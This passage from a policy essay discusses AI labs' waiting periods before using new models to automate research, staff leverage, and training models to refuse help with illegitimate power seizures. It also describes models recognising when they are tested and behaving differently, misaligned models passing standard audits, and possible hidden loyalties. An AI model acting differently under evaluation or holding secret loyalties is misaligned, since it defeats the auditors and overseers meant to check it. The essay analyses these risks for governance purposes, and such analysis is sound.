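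Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated how long various measures would delay the full automation of AI research and the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, used throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

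These are medians of very wide ranges, and they depend on the group's own model of AI progress. The estimate for the longer wait also generously assumes that the wait would apply to every incremental improvement. For comparison, Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. The pause also let Anthropic move people to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues, which a forecast of capabilities doesn't measure.

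Waiting periods would prolong researchers' leverage. If a new model could replace them, the company would still need them until the wait was over. Researchers who wanted to keep their jobs would therefore have a selfish reason to support waiting periods, which would also give the public more time, though the researchers' shares might lose value. But a two-month wait would give them little time to organise.

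Anthropic can drop its waiting period at any time, and Amodei describes it as an experiment. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides whether work is exempt or counts as improving capabilities. A technique for making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, could count as either. Employees can see which model an agent is using and what for, so for now they are the most likely to notice a breach. Later, an evaluator with access to the logs could do the same.

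Staff at Anthropic might be able to get the wait extended, since their managers already call 14 days a starting point. Google and OpenAI would lose more by going first, and a wait at one company helps any competitor without one. The wait therefore suits the conditional agreements between staff at different companies that Astral Codex Ten proposed, especially since each side could ask the other's evaluators whether their company was complying.

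### AI systems that refuse

If people can act as a check because they can refuse orders, developers could try to give the AI systems that replace them the same ability. In their work on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and that independent experts audit models for secret loyalties.

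Anthropic has already adopted part of this. The constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how Claude should behave, tells the model to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But the document covers Anthropic's main models and allows for specialised ones that don't fully fit it, and anyone plotting inside the company would presumably use one of those.

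If one engineer refuses an order, her manager can ask another. Copies of the same AI model tend to respond in similar ways, so if one reliably refuses, the manager can't expect to find many that won't. The same similarity makes this check on managers fragile, because retraining the model once would remove the refusal from every copy. By contrast, a manager would have to persuade a team of engineers one at a time, and any of them might tell others about the order.

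Auditors would also have trouble confirming that the refusal was still there. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's normal models from some that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. An auditor using those tests could also miss a hidden loyalty. It would help if auditors could see what went into the training, including the examples and the instructions behind them, as well as question the finished model.

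A model trained to refuse unlawful orders would still go along with most of what staff objected to in 2026. Coxon, for example, resigned over a race that is legal, and such a model would have continued his work. Developers would be reluctant to let a model refuse lawful work on the grounds that the company was reckless, so that kind of objection would have to come from evaluators, regulators or whichever people were still involved.

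Staff have more leverage over this safeguard than over a new law, because some of them write the rules for models' behaviour and train the models. They could insist that the rules apply to every model a company uses internally, including specialised ones, and that people who do not report to the chief executive approve any change. A company could easily accept this while it had no intention of breaking the rules. Today, an executive who wanted to remove the refusal would also need help from some of the researchers who trained it, and any of them could tell METR or the attorney general. Once agents do the training, the executive could instead order a model without such a rule to do this.
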